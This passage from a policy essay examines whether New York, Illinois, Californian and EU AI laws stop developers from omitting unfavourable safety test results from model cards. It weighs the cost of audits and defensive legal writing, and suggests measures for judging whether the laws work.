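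New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and, after amendments, closely resembles California's law. It requires developers to report serious incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California, and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. A developer could probably still comply while publishing only its favourable tests on everyday harms. The bill that the legislature first passed in 2025 would have helped more by requiring developers to keep records of their tests and results detailed enough for others to repeat the tests.

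Illinois's SB 315 provides the missing outside check by requiring independent audits of large developers from 2028. Whether auditors notice an omitted result will depend on what they have to check. If they check only whether the developer followed its own framework, they could approve a model card that reports only flattering tests, as long as the framework didn't require others. If they compare the developer's internal test records with its published results, they should find most careless omissions.

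The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but signing it is a recognised way for a developer to show that it complies with the AI Act. Before putting a model with the most serious risks on the market, a signatory sends a Model Report to the European Commission's AI Office. The report describes the developer's evaluations and their results, includes random samples of inputs and outputs, and attaches any reports by outside evaluators. Officials therefore see much more than readers of a model card do, and the random samples make it harder for the developer to show only favourable examples.

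The public may see only a summary, and only where publication is needed to assess or reduce the risks. A signatory could therefore publish a selective card while giving the AI Office a complete report. If it left a test out of both, officials might not notice, because the developer still supplies the list of evaluations. The maximum penalty is much larger than in California: 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer can also face this penalty for giving incomplete or misleading information in reply to a formal request.

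None of the Californian or European provisions described here requires a developer to register its tests in advance or count its runs. They do more to ensure that a document is published on time than to reveal what it omits.

### The case against heavier duties

Careful checking takes a lot of work. METR's November assessment of one question at one company occupied about two and a half full-time staff for eleven weeks, roughly half a year of work for one person. For an earlier review of Anthropic's chapter on chemical and biological risks, the research organisation SecureBio read 110 pages of extra material and asked more than 70 questions over two months. Anthropic can easily afford this, but it releases new models every few months, so a full audit of each would occupy a large share of the few people qualified to do one.

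Good tests are also expensive. Chris Canal, who runs the testing company EquiStamp, told Axios that a harder cybersecurity benchmark would need unpublished software flaws, which sell for $50,000 to $100,000 each. Requiring auditors to repeat every test would therefore be a poor use of money. Checking that the list of tests is complete and repeating a few at random would cost far less and address selective reporting more directly.

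Confidentiality is a fair reason not to publish dangerous details, but a weaker reason to keep them from an auditor. Brundage and colleagues suggest a summary for the public and a full report for the company's board and, in some cases, a regulator. That doesn't settle who decides what to remove. Anthropic's reason for cutting METR's evidence was that the evidence might speed up other developers. That could be a real safety concern, but the cuts would also protect Anthropic's business. A regulator with the full text could judge whether the cuts were justified.

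Poor audits could also do harm by making an incomplete card look trustworthy. If developers choose and pay their auditors, auditors who ask few questions may get the most work. This is a good reason to settle the rules on auditor independence before making audits compulsory, and Illinois has little time to do so.

The hardest objection to answer is that legal duties change how companies write. If a scientist would report that self-harm scores fell by eight points for unknown reasons, a lawyer worried about liability might prefer "broadly comparable performance" or advise against running the test. SB 53 prohibits false or misleading statements about whether a large developer is following its framework, which makes it safer for the developer to promise less in that framework.

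In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) describes a complaint by Nathan Calvin, a critic of Anthropic, that the company had supplemented its Responsible Scaling Policy with a separate, weaker "frontier compliance framework" that placed no binding requirements on the models it uses internally. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended the framework as necessary for flexibility. He has a point, because a company that could be fined for breaking ambitious promises might stop making them. But readers then have two documents, and the less demanding one has legal force.

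Legislators could reduce defensive writing by penalising developers more heavily for omitting a result than for reporting a bad one, and by protecting those that promptly correct an honest error. A plain table of results also leaves lawyers less room for vague wording than a summary. Some defensive writing would remain, but listing every test would be more useful to readers than discussing only some of them candidly.

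### How to tell whether a law has worked

Longer model cards would be poor evidence that a law had worked, since cards were growing before any of these laws took effect. More published results would be better evidence, but could also reflect new risks or cheaper testing. Researchers need measures that relate directly to omissions, and figures from before the law for comparison.

One such measure is the share of changes between cards that a developer points out. The earlier comparison of chapters on harmful requests covered only two pairs of cards, but anyone could repeat the count for more developers and chapters. Other measures are the number of days between a model's release and its card, and the share of significant declines that appear in the summary.

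Researchers could also use the laws' limits to test whether the laws improve reporting. California's law covers tests for catastrophic risk but mostly leaves out everyday harms. If companies' reporting of weapons tests improves after 2026 while their reporting of self-harm tests stays the same, the law is a likely cause. If both improve equally, the cause may be something else, such as public pressure or better software. A company might distort the comparison by moving staff from one subject to the other.

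Enforcement also matters, as it did for clinical trials. Several years without an investigation or a fine could mean that developers are complying or that nobody is checking, and readers can't tell which from the public cards.

Auditors could settle that question by publishing each developer's annual share of completed safety tests whose results never appeared in a model card, without revealing what the tests contained. Some omissions would be justified, so auditors would need to briefly break down the share by reason, such as faulty software or dangerous details. If the share fell after audits began in Illinois, and the auditors had searched the test records themselves, that would be good evidence that the law had changed what developers report.
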